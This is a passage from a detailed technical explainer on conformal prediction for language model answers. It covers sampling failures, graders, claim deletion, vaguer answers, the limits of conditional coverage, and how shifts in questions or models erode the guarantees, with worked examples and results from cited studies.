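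The split is more useful when α is below the floor. At α = 5%, Li and colleagues' rule has no solution, but Hu and colleagues' method returns the whole pool and still gives a bound of 12.3%, which a designer can report to users.

### How the grader moves the floor

Hu and colleagues also show how much the floor depends on what counts as a right answer. They gave LLaMA-3.1-8B trivia questions and used a program to rate each response's similarity to the reference answer. The table gives the share of questions with no admissible sample at several similarity thresholds. The last row uses a different grader, which requires one answer to entail the other and no contradiction between them.

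| Grader | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity 0.5 | 1.07% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Similarity 0.6 | 4.86% | 3.40% | 2.35% |
| Similarity 0.65 | 8.76% | 6.32% | 4.68% |
| Similarity 0.7 | 13.49% | 10.06% | 7.57% |
| Entailment | 17.79% | 13.81% | 10.73% |

With 20 samples from the same model, raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies sampling failures by 17. A designer could promise 95% coverage at a required similarity of 0.65, but not at 0.7.

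Increasing the number of samples from five to twenty lowers the failure rate, the share of questions with no right answer among the samples, only from 13.49% to 7.57%. If every question had the same chance of a right answer on each draw, the rate would fall to about 0.03%. Some questions are much harder than others, and on the hardest the model almost never gives a right answer, so further samples mostly repeat its errors.

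Choosing a lenient grader to lower the floor would be a mistake, because it makes the guarantee less meaningful. Two sentences that differ only in the year can be very similar, and if the grader accepts 1901 when the correct answer is 1904, a set containing only 1901 counts as a success. A 99% guarantee under such a grader could mean less to a user than a 90% guarantee under a strict one.

A grader that wrongly rejects good responses is safer than one that wrongly accepts bad ones. Quach and colleagues prove that if the grader used for calibration accepts only responses that are truly acceptable, the guarantee also holds for true acceptability, even if the grader rejects some good responses. Exact match comes close to meeting this condition for short answers. The drawback is that a stricter grader accepts fewer responses, which raises the lowest error rate the method can guarantee and makes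 the sets larger.

The proof requires that no wrong answers be accepted. A high similarity requirement rejects more wrong answers than a low one, but it may still accept some.

### Larger and newer models

Most of these tests used open models far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their floors shouldn't be read as limits on current models. Larger models clearly have fewer sampling failures. Under the entailment grader with 20 samples, LLaMA-3.1-70B had them on 4.50% of the trivia questions, compared with 10.73% for the 8B version.

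Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, so a stronger model may gain less from sets when it is wrong. It may also need them less often.

The floor still appears in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, November 2026), which tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The paper defines "matchability" as the share of questions whose reference answer appears in the pool. Coverage can't exceed this share, so if only 40% of pools contain the reference answer, a 90% coverage target can't be met.

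Azizi's system samples answers to several rewordings of each question, which can show why the answers disagree. If the answers differ mainly between rewordings, the question may be ambiguous, and the system could ask the user what they meant. A question about the capital of South Africa is ambiguous, for example, because the country has three, one for each branch of government. If the answers differ when the wording stays the same, the model probably lacks the fact, and it would make more sense to search or abstain.

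Before any sampling, a classifier also predicts whether the pool will contain the reference answer, so that a designer can calibrate separately on the questions that look feasible. If the prediction is wrong for a share ρ of these questions, their coverage is guaranteed to be between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ, or between 82% and 92% when α is 10% and ρ is 8%. In the evaluations that used the classifier, coverage averaged 65% on all questions and 74% on the questions it selected, so about a quarter of the selected questions still had sets with no right answer.

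## The view that one shorter or vaguer answer is better than a set

A person who asks a chatbot for a short biography expects one biography. A system that returned five, with a guarantee that at least one was free of errors, would leave the reader to work out which one. Critics of sets want the model to handle uncertainty within a single text, by leaving out shaky claims or making them less precise. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes sets of responses as difficult to interpret and act on. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) accepts that sets may suit some question answering, but not the varied tasks people give chatbots.

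A single text can have the same kind of guarantee as a set, because every statement already stands for a set of possibilities. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born in Hodgenville, in Louisville or anywhere else in the state. Mohri and Hashimoto define the set behind a statement *y* as all the statements that entail it:

$$E(y) = \{\,y' : y' \Rightarrow y\,\}$$

A statement is right exactly when the set of answers consistent with it contains the true answer. Making the statement less specific enlarges this set, so a designer can use conformal prediction to decide how specific a text should be.

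### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto call their method conformal factuality. It makes a text less specific by removing claims:

1. Split the model's response into separate claims.
2. Score each claim. One of their scores compares the claim with five more responses to the same question, adding a point for each that supports it and subtracting one for each that contradicts it.
3. For each of *n* calibration questions, find the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is right.
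4. Choose one of these *n* thresholds by the ranking rule of split conformal prediction, so that it is high enough for at least a share 1 − α of the calibration questions.
5. For a new question, delete every claim that scores below this threshold and join the others into a text.

If the questions are exchangeable, the claims left in the text are all correct with probability at least 1 − α, by the same ranking argument as for prediction sets. The guarantee applies to the whole text, so a text with one false claim among ten counts as a failure, and a text with no claims left counts as correct.

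Suppose someone asks a model for a short account of the Harrowmere library, and it makes five claims. Each claim's score is the share of twenty other samples that support it. The thresholds in this example are invented.

| Claim | Score | Right? | α = 0.20, threshold 0.50 | α = 0.10, threshold 0.75 | α = 0.05, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stands on Market Street | 0.95 | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep |
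| It is built of red brick | 0.85 | Yes | Keep | Keep | Delete |
| A mill owner paid for it | 0.70 | Yes | Keep | Delete | Delete |
| It opened in 1901 | 0.45 | No | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Its first librarian was Edith Crane | 0.20 | Yes | Delete | Delete | Delete |

At a risk level of 10%, the user reads that the library is on Market Street and is built of red brick. Both claims are true, but the system has deleted two other true claims along with the false one.

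A lower risk level makes a prediction set longer and a filtered text shorter. Filtering can meet any risk level, because an empty text contains no errors, but a prediction set fails whenever the candidate pool has no right answer.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, using 50 questions from each of three collections, and checked the claims by hand. For biographies, the share of responses with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the method removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed a quarter of the claims. For competition mathematics, the share rose by a similar amount, and the method removed a tenth of the claims. With only 25 calibration questions in each random split, the results varied, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

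The guarantee also assumes that joining the surviving claims adds no new ones. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to join them, which could have introduced errors.

### Keeping more of the text

The threshold removes many true claims because the scores only weakly separate true claims from false ones. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions answered by GPT-3.5, with a 90% guarantee, the share of claims kept rose from 24% to 39%.

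Since 39% is still low, they also let the guaranteed probability vary by question, setting it low enough to keep about 70% of the claims. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the texts were free of unsupported claims. That match depends on GPT-3.5's own judgement of whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

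This approach works only if the user sees the probability. Someone reading an ordinary paragraph about vaccines would not guess that it had up to a 37% chance of containing an error.

### Calibrating which responses the model gives

Deletion works badly when later claims depend on earlier ones, as in a proof. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, leave each response whole and calibrate which responses the system may return. A second model rates each claim *c<sub>i</sub>* from 0 to 1, assuming that the claims before it are right. The score of the whole response *y* is the product of these ratings:

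$$S(y \mid x) = \prod_i s(c_i \mid x, c_{<i})$$

The system returns a response only if its score is at least τ, a threshold chosen with calibration data. This amounts to sampling from the model's distribution with all low-scoring responses removed, and that distribution is the "posterior" in the title.

Sometimes no response scores high enough, so the system must be able to abstain. Emmenegger and colleagues give abstention a fixed weight of 10% before applying the threshold and divide the other 90% equally among twenty sampled responses, so each gets 4.5%. If four responses pass, their combined weight is 18%, so the system returns one of them with probability 18/28, or 64%, and otherwise abstains. It always abstains if none pass, and it still abstains 10% of the time if all twenty pass.

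The guarantee limits how often the system returns a response with a false claim, and abstentions count as correct. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the method clearly beat deletion on mathematics. Deletion very often left solutions incomplete once the target reached 60%. With posterior sampling, the share of returned solutions that were complete increased as the target rose.

The results on biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated the biographies from posterior sampling above those from deletion when only answered questions counted, but deletion scored higher when abstentions counted too. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim. The comparison may be a little unfair to deletion, because Emmenegger and colleagues removed whole sentences, which can discard a true claim along with a false one.

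### How much survives in newer models

The most recent test suggests that deleting claims can leave very little of the answers to question-answering benchmarks. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia up to three times before answering each question, then deleted low-scoring claims from its answers. With a 95% target on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, only 17% of the answers kept any claims.

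The next table shows the share of all questions answered with a text that contains at least one claim and no unsupported claims. Figures marked "≈" come from multiplying two published averages. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one page.

| Questions | No deletion | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 65% | ≈62% | ≈43% | ≈15% |
| HotpotQA | 81% | ≈81% | ≈71% | ≈35% |
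| TriviaQA | 85% | ≈84% | ≈67% | ≈49% |

Deletion never gave more users a fully supported answer than leaving the text alone, but it did remove bad answers. On Natural Questions, it cut the share of users who received a text with an unsupported claim from 35% to about 2% at the 95% target. In the older biography tests, however, deletion turned many faulty texts into correct ones. Biographies probably gain more because they make many claims, so a text can lose several and still be worth reading.

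The 95% column may be too pessimistic. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 questions at a time, so the rule for a 95% target set the threshold at the highest score that any unsupported claim had received. A single high-scoring error could therefore remove most of the answers, and more calibration data would allow a less extreme threshold. The same model also wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them.

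After a filter deletes claims from a response, the remaining text may not answer the question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, measure whether that text contains enough correct information to recover the answer. They gave the models enough reference material to answer each question, so an empty response was a system failure and not a sensible refusal. High factuality targets still often produced empty or uninformative texts. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also warns that a filter can meet its guarantee but keep too few claims to be useful.

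Better scores should help, but using a larger scoring model may not improve them. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to check entailment matched or beat much larger language models at scoring, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The answer to a short factual question contains few claims to delete. If the whole answer is "It opened in 1901", the system can either keep that one claim or delete it, and deleting it amounts to abstaining.

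### Making the answer vaguer

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make such an answer vaguer instead of deleting it. They treat a precise statement as a small set of possible answers and a vaguer one as a larger set. "I don't know" is the set of every possible answer, which is why it is never wrong. Abstaining is therefore the vaguest response, and a system can give a more precise one instead.

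Their system draws 100 samples, groups them by meaning and starts with the largest cluster. It then adds other clusters, starting with those closest to the answers already included. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appeared in more samples. At each step, a language model writes a statement that should be true of the answers in the set and false of those outside it. Calibration data determine what share of the samples a statement has to cover.

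With closeness measured in years, the Harrowmere samples would give this sequence:

| Years included | Share of samples | Possible statement | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 45% | "It opened in 1901" | No |
| 1899, 1901 | 60% | "It opened between 1899 and 1901" | No |
| 1899, 1901, 1904 | 90% | "It opened between 1899 and 1904" | Yes |
| 1899, 1901, 1904, 1911 | 100% | "It opened between 1899 and 1911" | Yes |
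| Every year | – | "I don't know" | Never false |

The method adds 1899 before 1904 because 1899 is nearer to 1901, although 1904 has twice as many samples. If statements must cover at least 60% of the samples, the user gets "between 1899 and 1901", which is wrong. A set built by frequency would pass 60% with {1901, 1904}, which contains the right year, 1904. Jiang and colleagues accept this drawback because a set built by frequency is often hard to describe in one phrase.

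GPT-4o's precise answers were right 38.2% of the time on SimpleQA, and vaguer answers from a small Llama 3 model were right more often. The grader accepted any relevant statement consistent with the reference, so this doesn't mean the small model knew more. On the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, for example, "Kiev" and a cultural centre "in central or eastern Ukraine" were wrong, but a cultural centre "of Ukraine" was right. As the statements covered more samples, they became more accurate, but a separate measure of their informativeness fell steadily.

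Jiang and colleagues also report that vaguer answers beat abstention by a wide margin on SimpleQA. They compared a system that declined, say, 40% of questions with one whose statements covered 40% of the samples on average. Those are different kinds of loss, so the size of the margin means little. A better-supported advantage of vaguer answers is that every user received some answer.

The match between a statement and its set is only approximate. One of the researchers read 53 of the statements and marked which sampled answers each one allowed. About 19% of the marked answers were outside the intended set, and the researcher left about 9% of the answers inside it unmarked. These mismatches don't break the guarantee, because the calibration step grades the finished statements, but they mean that a reader can't reliably infer from a statement which answers were in its set.

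### Returning a category or a range

Zhang, Li and Bastani (2025), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, fix in advance which categories or ranges the system may use, so it cannot rewrite answers freely. In their picture-labelling example, an ordinary prediction set contains "balance beam", "horizontal bar" and "parallel bars", while the structured set is the single label "gymnastic apparatus", which is easier to understand for someone who knows little about gymnastics. The designer sets the maximum number of categories, and the system looks for the combination that covers the fewest specific answers while reaching a calibrated total probability.

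A single category can be much broader than the list it replaces. In *Conformal Structured Prediction*, Llama-3.1-70B answered questions whose answer was a year from 1970 to 2020 and got only about a third right. One question asked when the building 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the right answer was 1979. The table shows the results with a 10% error limit for the structured sets.

| Form of answer | Answer | Years covered |
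|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set | 1979, 1997, 2007, 2016, 2017, 2019 | 6 |
| Up to four ranges | 1979, 1997, 2007, 2015–2019 | 8 |
| One range | 1979–2019 | 41 |

The single range is the simplest answer but the least useful, because it rules out only ten of the 51 possible years. Four ranges give nearly as much information as the ordinary set, but the user still has to read a list.

### "1901 or 1904" and "the early 1900s"

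The demand for one reply is a strong objection to returning several biographies but a weak one to returning a set of short answers, because one reply can contain the whole set. "It opened in 1901 or 1904" gives every answer in {1901, 1904}. A vague phrase can also be equivalent to a set, as "one of the two Carolinas" is to "North Carolina or South Carolina".

A vague phrase usually covers more possibilities than the set does. If the town archive has one minute book per year, a researcher given "the early 1900s" may need to open ten books instead of the two needed with the set. The phrase loses even more information when the candidates are names. Jiang and colleagues offer "a coastal city" as a safe answer for the largest city in the United States, but "New York or Los Angeles" would give the user far more information.

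Deletion can also hide alternatives. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and added that it needed more information to know which one the user meant. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter deleted everything except the entry for a blues guitarist. A user who wanted the American football player would have received a biography of the guitarist, with no mention of the others.

But a vague phrase covers more years than the set, so it can be right when the set is wrong. If the library had opened in 1903, a year that the model never produced, {1901, 1904} would be wrong and "the early 1900s" would still be true. This depends on the right answer being close to the sampled ones, which is plausible for dates and quantities, where wrong answers are often near misses. It is much less plausible when the choice is between two proteins or two people, where the user needs the names themselves.

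A system could also combine a vaguer answer with a set, as in "in the early 1900s, possibly 1901 or 1904". The designer would calibrate the vaguer answer and offer the two years only as leads to check.

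## Whether the guarantee covers the question being asked

Coverage of 90% means that, over many questions like those in the calibration data, about 90% of the sets contain an admissible answer. Someone who receives {1901, 1904} from a system with 90% coverage will probably conclude that there is a 90% chance that one of the two years is right, but the chance for that particular question can be much lower, and the user can't tell from the set when it is.

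### An average over easy and hard questions

Suppose that 80% of users' questions are easy and 20% are hard, and that the system does much better on the easy ones.

| Type of question | Share of questions | Coverage | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97.5% | 78% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The system meets its 90% target exactly, but two in five users with a hard question get a set with no right answer. The 90% is marginal coverage, the average over all questions. Conditional coverage is the coverage for one type of question, such as the 60% for hard questions, or even for a single question.

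We can calculate conditional coverage for the Harrowmere question because its probabilities are invented. Suppose the model answers 1904 with a probability of 30% and the threshold is 0.70. Then 1904 enters the set only if it appears in at least six of the twenty samples, which happens 58% of the time. If many people asked this question, about 42% of them would get a set without the right year, even though the system's claim of 90% coverage is true.

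Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average. The predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and says that both groups could object to calling 5% the probability of error.

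### Why no method can guarantee 90% for every question

Ideally, a system would have 90% coverage on every question, whatever the questions and answers were like. Building on a result by Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Vovk proved that such a system would have to return nearly useless sets. In a multiple-choice test, every option, right or wrong, would have to be in the set at least 90% of the time. With four options, the average set would contain at least 3.6 of them, which is no better than the system could do by using random numbers as scores.

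To see why, suppose the calibration data don't include the Harrowmere question. Imagine a second world with the same model and calibration data, but where the library opened in 1911. The system returns the same sets with the same probabilities in both worlds. In the second world, 1911 must be in the set 90% of the time, so it must also be there 90% of the time in our world, where it is wrong. The same argument applies to every other year.

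Strictly, the theorem concerns questions that have no chance of appearing in the calibration data. Any question that people type has some chance of appearing, but this changes the result little. If one question in a million is the Harrowmere question, the chance that a set of 1,000 calibration questions includes it is at most 0.1%. Each wrong option must then enter the set at least 89.9% of the time. Vovk allows an exception for a question so common that the designer can calibrate on copies of it alone, but the designer would then already have the answer.

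When the answer can be any number, the sets would need infinite expected length. A system that chooses from twenty samples can't produce such sets, so it can't offer this guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility in a different way.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker aim, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least, say, 20% of questions. A crude way to achieve this is to require 98% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in one such group, they would be 2% of all questions and so at most 10% of the group. They proved that, when answers are numbers, no method that achieves this aim can give essentially shorter intervals than the crude one. For open questions, 98% coverage may be out of reach because of sampling failures.

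These results apply to methods that assume nothing about how questions and answers are related. If similar questions have similar score distributions, a method can get close to conditional coverage with enough data. That assumption is risky for factual questions. A model may easily answer when the public library opened in one town and be unable to answer for another, even though the two questions differ only in the town's name.

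### Calibrating by topic or by prompt

A designer can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance. In Vovk's method, the designer sorts the calibration questions into categories and sets a separate threshold for each. If the questions are exchangeable, coverage is at least 90% in every category. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists this among several partial ways around the impossibility result. In the Harrowmere example, if questions about local history needed a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.70, the set would grow to {1899, 1901, 1904}.

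Setting a separate threshold for each topic takes more calibration data, because coverage varies more when each calibration set is small. With 1,000 questions and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1 percentage point. If the designer divides those questions into twenty topics of fifty, the standard deviation within each topic rises to about 4 points, according to a formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues. Coverage within a topic is also still an average, so it can be much lower for the most obscure questions.

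Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, adjust the threshold to each prompt without using categories. They train a small neural network to predict, from a numerical representation of the prompt's meaning, how strict the threshold needs to be. They divide each score by this prediction and calibrate one threshold on separate data. The marginal guarantee still holds if the network's predictions are poor, but coverage will be uneven across prompts.

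The test used long answers from which the system deletes doubtful claims, so coverage here is the share of answers with no false claim left. The answers fell into eight categories, including books, cities and landmarks, and the target coverage was 80%. The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Model and method | Coverage, lowest to highest category | Average distance from target |
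|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one threshold | 73–86% | 3.60 points |
| Mistral 7B, adjusted to the prompt | 79–82% | 0.87 points |
| Mistral 7B, one threshold per category | 80–81% | 0.33 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, one threshold | 65–88% | 6.45 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, adjusted to the prompt | 78–81% | 0.85 points |
| Gemma-3 12B, one threshold per category | 79–81% | 0.50 points |

Adjusting the threshold removed most of the unevenness between categories but did not make the texts much more useful, because the system still deleted more than 80% of Mistral's claims in every category. Results also varied more from split to split than they did with one threshold. Rubashevskii and colleagues found a similar improvement on multiple-choice questions, but they didn't test sets of free-form answers, where a stricter threshold can't supply a missing answer.

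### When the questions change

All these methods assume that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. This assumption can fail in use even when nothing is wrong with the model. If half the questions in the first example were hard instead of a fifth, coverage would fall from 90% to about 79%. A user who brings only hard questions, perhaps because a web search answers the easy ones, gets 60% coverage.

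New topics have a similar effect. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* calibrated on one exam subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. For several of the 16 models, coverage was below the 90% target on more than half of the pairs. Chen and colleagues found that guarantees for texts with claims deleted also often failed when the calibration data came from a different source. Scores based on entailment seemed robust with one small scoring model but not with another, so a designer can't assume that a score that is robust to one change will be robust to another.

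Facts also change after calibration. Suppose the calibration questions are about who runs various public libraries, and the model usually gives the right name in every sample. When some of those people retire, the model will repeat their names just as consistently, so the answer sets for those libraries will contain only the old names. If nobody updates the reference answers, the grader will still accept the old names, and measured coverage will still look adequate.

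Follow-up questions differ from calibration questions because the model also sees the earlier conversation, which may contain its own mistakes. In a related case, *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models saw unanimous wrong answers from other AI agents before answering.

Even if each set has 90% coverage, the chance that several sets all contain a right answer can be much lower. For five questions, it is 59% if failures are independent (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and 50% if failures never coincide.

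### When the model changes

Coverage can also fall sharply when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models with twelve combinations of temperature and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory). The table shows the models' average coverage at a temperature of 0.5 and the lowest precision, after calibration with either the same settings or one of the other eleven combinations. The target was 90%.

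| Test | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying text) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

In a fourth test, which involved choosing actions on a mobile phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Some mismatches raised coverage, so a designer can't predict from the size of a mismatch how it will affect coverage.

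The Harrowmere example shows how temperature does this. If the four years are multiple-choice options with probabilities of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The results are about 62%, 28%, 7% and 3%. The score for 1904 rises from 0.70 to 0.72. If the designer calibrated at the higher temperature and the threshold is 0.70, then 1904 drops out and the user gets {1901}. The smaller set makes the system look more certain, although the model itself has not changed.

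Replacing a model with a newer version could change the scores by more or less than this. The experiment didn't test that, but the proof fails in the same way. A designer who knows about an update can run the same calibration questions through the new version and set a new threshold. If the settings may vary without notice, the designer can calibrate for each likely combination and use the highest threshold. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, this restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. Mixing calibration data from all the settings worked much less well, and left coverage on MMLU-Pro at 68.6%.

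### What weighting can repair

If only the mix of questions changes, the designer can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The weight of a question *x* is

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common } x \text{ is among new questions}}{\text{how common } x \text{ is in the calibration data}}$$

Suppose hard questions make up 20% of the calibration data but 50% of new questions. Each hard calibration question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each easy one gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The designer sets the threshold by total weight instead of by number of questions, which brings average coverage on the new mix back to at least 90%. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. By the usual formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², 1,000 calibration questions with these weights count as about 640 equally weighted ones.

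Nobody knows how common each possible question is, so *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* estimates the weights by representing each question's meaning as 384 numbers and training a classifier to distinguish the calibration questions from a batch of new ones. This made the sets modestly larger and raised median coverage for all 16 models. It helped most on the pairs of subjects where ordinary calibration had done worst.

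The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. With exact weights, a question unlike anything in the calibration data would get a set containing every option, which is valid but useless. The method avoids this by limiting the new question's weight, but this weakens the guarantee because coverage can then fall below the target. The size of the shortfall depends on how much the scores have changed, which nobody can calculate without the answers to the new questions.

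Weighting also does almost nothing when a fact or the model changes, because the new questions look like the old ones. Every weight is therefore close to 1, and the threshold hardly changes.

Another approach is to find a score that stays more reliable on new topics. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang and colleagues measure, at each layer of the network, how much seeing the question makes the model's answer more predictable. They add up these amounts and average the result with the answer's share of the samples. When they calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, an average of 11.9% of sets across five models lacked a right answer, compared with 14.4% for an earlier method. The sets were also smaller, averaging 1.80 answers rather than 2.17. Lower figures on both measures are good evidence of a better score. But 11.9% would still exceed a 10% limit, and Wang and colleagues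 do not claim to restore the guarantee. The method also needs access to the model's internal states.

### What coverage does not measure

Even when every assumption holds, coverage measures only whether a set contains at least one answer that the grader accepts, not how many wrong answers come with it. Suppose each of 100 questions has one right answer, and 90 of the sets contain it. Users receive 110 wrong answers if each set has two candidates, and 310 if each has four.

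Ambiguous questions may have several right answers. Suppose the Harrowmere library opened in a rented room in 1889 and moved into its own building in 1904. If the reference answer is 1904, the set {1904} counts as a success even for a user who meant the rented room. If the set is {1889, 1904}, a user who assumes that only one year can be right will throw away a true answer. A longer set could therefore mean that the model is unsure of a fact or that the question has two meanings, and the user would need to respond differently to each.

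A question can also rest on a false premise. If someone asks what year the Harrowmere library burned down, and it never did, every year is wrong. A set such as {1911, 1923} also falsely implies that there was a fire. A designer can include such questions in the calibration data, with "it never burned down" as the reference answer, so that sets of years count as failures. If the calibration data contain only questions with true premises, the guarantee does not cover this one.

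Measured coverage also depends on the grader's accuracy. If measured coverage is 90%, but 4 of every 100 sets count as successes only because the grader accepted a wrong answer, true coverage is 86%. More calibration data would not reveal this error.

### A confident set that is wrong

The most misleading failure is a set whose only member is wrong. If all twenty samples wrongly give 1911 as the year the library opened, that year gets the lowest possible score under Hu and colleagues' method, so the set is {1911} whatever threshold the designer chooses.

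Such errors can occur even with 90% coverage. For example, all twenty samples might agree on half of the questions, with the shared answer right on 88% of them. On the other half, the samples might disagree and the sets have 92% coverage. Overall coverage would be 90%, but the sets that look most certain would fail more often than the rest. Real systems may do better, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In the multiple-choice experiments of 2023 described earlier, sets with one option were right close to 90% of the time in most subjects.

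A designer can look for this problem by calibrating separately on the questions where all samples agree. In the example, no threshold would reach 90%, so the designer would learn that unanimous answers need another check, such as a search or a second model. Users can't discover this themselves, because they see only one year with a 90% guarantee attached. They have less reason to doubt it than if the system had given an ordinary answer.

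### Whether other approaches avoid these limits

Defenders of sets can reply that the alternatives have most of the same weaknesses, stated less openly. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is an average too. Vovk points out that the ordinary error estimate from held-out questions is "not example conditional at all". An abstention threshold also comes from other people's questions, and an error that the model repeats in every sample will pass it easily. Wang and colleagues note that token probabilities, entropy and agreement between samples can all become unreliable when the questions change. The learned filter trained on trivia, for example, got 43% of its answers wrong on real Google queries. Papers on conformal prediction at least state the assumption of exchangeability, so a designer knows what to check.

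This reply is largely right. Someone who rejects sets because 90% is only an average can't consistently trust a confidence score of 90%, which may not even be right on average. But abstention has some advantages. Answering "I don't know" does not imply that the library burned down. If the questions become harder, a designer can raise the abstention threshold until errors are rare, whereas no threshold for sets can make up for sampling failures. A single answer with a link to the town's records also gives the user evidence about this particular question, which a coverage figure cannot do.

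The reply also doesn't justify printing "90% certain" beside a set. An accurate label would be "Sets made this way contained a right answer for 90% of our test questions." It would be more informative if it gave the figure for the topic, along with the model version and the date of the test.

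## Whether sets help the people and programs that receive them

A set can contain the right answer and still not help the person who receives it. Someone filling in a date field who receives {1901, 1904} has to pick one year, and coverage doesn't help them pick. The second year is useful only if they have some way to choose between the two.

### What a second candidate is worth

Suppose the shares in the Harrowmere samples are true probabilities, so 1901 is right with probability 0.45 and 1904 with probability 0.30. A right answer earns 1 point. The town archive has one minute book per year. Reading one takes *c* points off the score and shows whether the library opened that year.

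A user who copies "1901" is right 45% of the time. A user with the set can check 1904 in the minute book, write 1904 if the book confirms it and 1901 otherwise, and be right 75% of the time. Checking therefore raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, and it is worthwhile only if the burden of checking is less than 30% of the value of a right answer.

The table also shows the results when a wrong answer loses a point, as it does under the penalties used to decide when a model should abstain.

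| What the user does | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the field blank | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Copies 1901 | 45% | 55% | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Picks one of the two years at random | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.375 | −0.25 |
| Checks 1904, otherwise writes 1901 | 75% | 25% | 0.75 − *c* | 0.50 − *c* |

When errors do harm, the maximum value of a check rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because without one the user does best to leave the field blank. But a user who can't check and takes the top candidate gains nothing from the set. If the system lists the years in date order without their shares, the user may not know which candidate is the top one, and picking at random is worse than getting a single answer.

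A user's knowledge can rule out answers in a set, as a check can. Suppose the user has a photograph from 1902 that shows an empty plot where the library now stands. That rules out 1899 and 1901, leaving a total probability of 0.40. The year 1904 has 0.30 of that, so it is now right with probability 75%. If the system had returned only "1901", the user could have told from the photograph that the answer was wrong but would have had no other answer to consider.

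A set of answers helps only if the user has information or tests that the model lacks. Otherwise, the user can do no better than choose the model's top-ranked answer, which is the one it would have returned as a single answer.

The size of the gain also depends on how often the extra candidates include a right answer that the single answer missed. In tests reported in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), sets contained the right answer on 76–88% of questions that models answered from memory. A standard model's single answer was right on 62–77%, and lists of its top answers, cut to the same length as the sets, contained a right one on 66–86%. If the lowest figures for sets and single answers come from the same test, and the highest figures do too, sets add between 10 and 15 points over a single answer. That gain would justify checking the extra candidates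 only if the checks took fairly little effort.

### Experiments with people

The most careful test of whether people benefit is a randomized trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They recruited 450 people online and gave each one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Everyone saw all ten or twenty possible labels on the screen. One group got no help from a model, another also saw a model's top three labels, and another saw a conformal set with about the same coverage as the top three.

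The next table gives the size of the improvement as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Task | Model's top label right | Average set size | Sets compared with no help | Sets compared with top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
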